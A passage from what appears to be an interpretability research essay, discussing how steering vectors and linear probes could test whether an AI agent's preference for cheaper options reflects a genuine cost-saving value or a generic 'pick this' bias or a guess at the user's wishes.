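A general "pick this" direction, like the one in Gemma, could pass the steering test regardless of why the agent picked the cheap options. Adding it to the words about the repair would make the agent choose the repair, just as adding it to the words about a poem would make the agent write the poem. One safeguard is to add the direction equally to both options. A general liking should then roughly cancel out, while a concern for cost should still favour the cheaper option. If the direction represents a concern for cost, it also shouldn't affect choices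 where cost is irrelevant, such as the colour of a calendar.

A probe's success within one domain would be weak evidence of a value. After Gilg and colleagues removed their direction from Gemma's activity, newly trained probes still predicted preferences on familiar topics but failed on unfamiliar ones. The angle between two directions can also mislead. Probes trained on different personas pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), yet they partly predicted each other's preferences. Researchers should therefore check whether a probe trained on choices about headphones predicts choices about flights, not just whether the headphone and flight directions line up.

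No published study seems to have run this experiment on cheap picks, but related work suggests that parts of it are feasible. *BACH-V* (2026) reports that probes for particular values responded to those values in both abstract descriptions and concrete decisions, and that steering the model along those probes affected its decisions. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) steered a model's risk aversion in a choice between a stock fund and US Treasuries, and steering adjusted it more smoothly than rewording the prompt did.

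Even if a model had a single direction for saving money, it could represent the agent's own wish to save or the user's. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compared the directions for values that models express on their own with those for values that a prompt assigns to them, and found that the two partly overlapped. Some overlap between an agent's default thrift and its response to "the user wants to save" therefore wouldn't settle the question. Researchers could instead read the probe in the test where the user's employer pays. If the agent was guessing what the user wanted, the cheap pair's score should fall.

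A negative result would be harder to interpret. If steering failed to change repairs, the model might have no general aim of saving, or it might have one that a single direction can't control, as may be the case for Qwen's task preferences.
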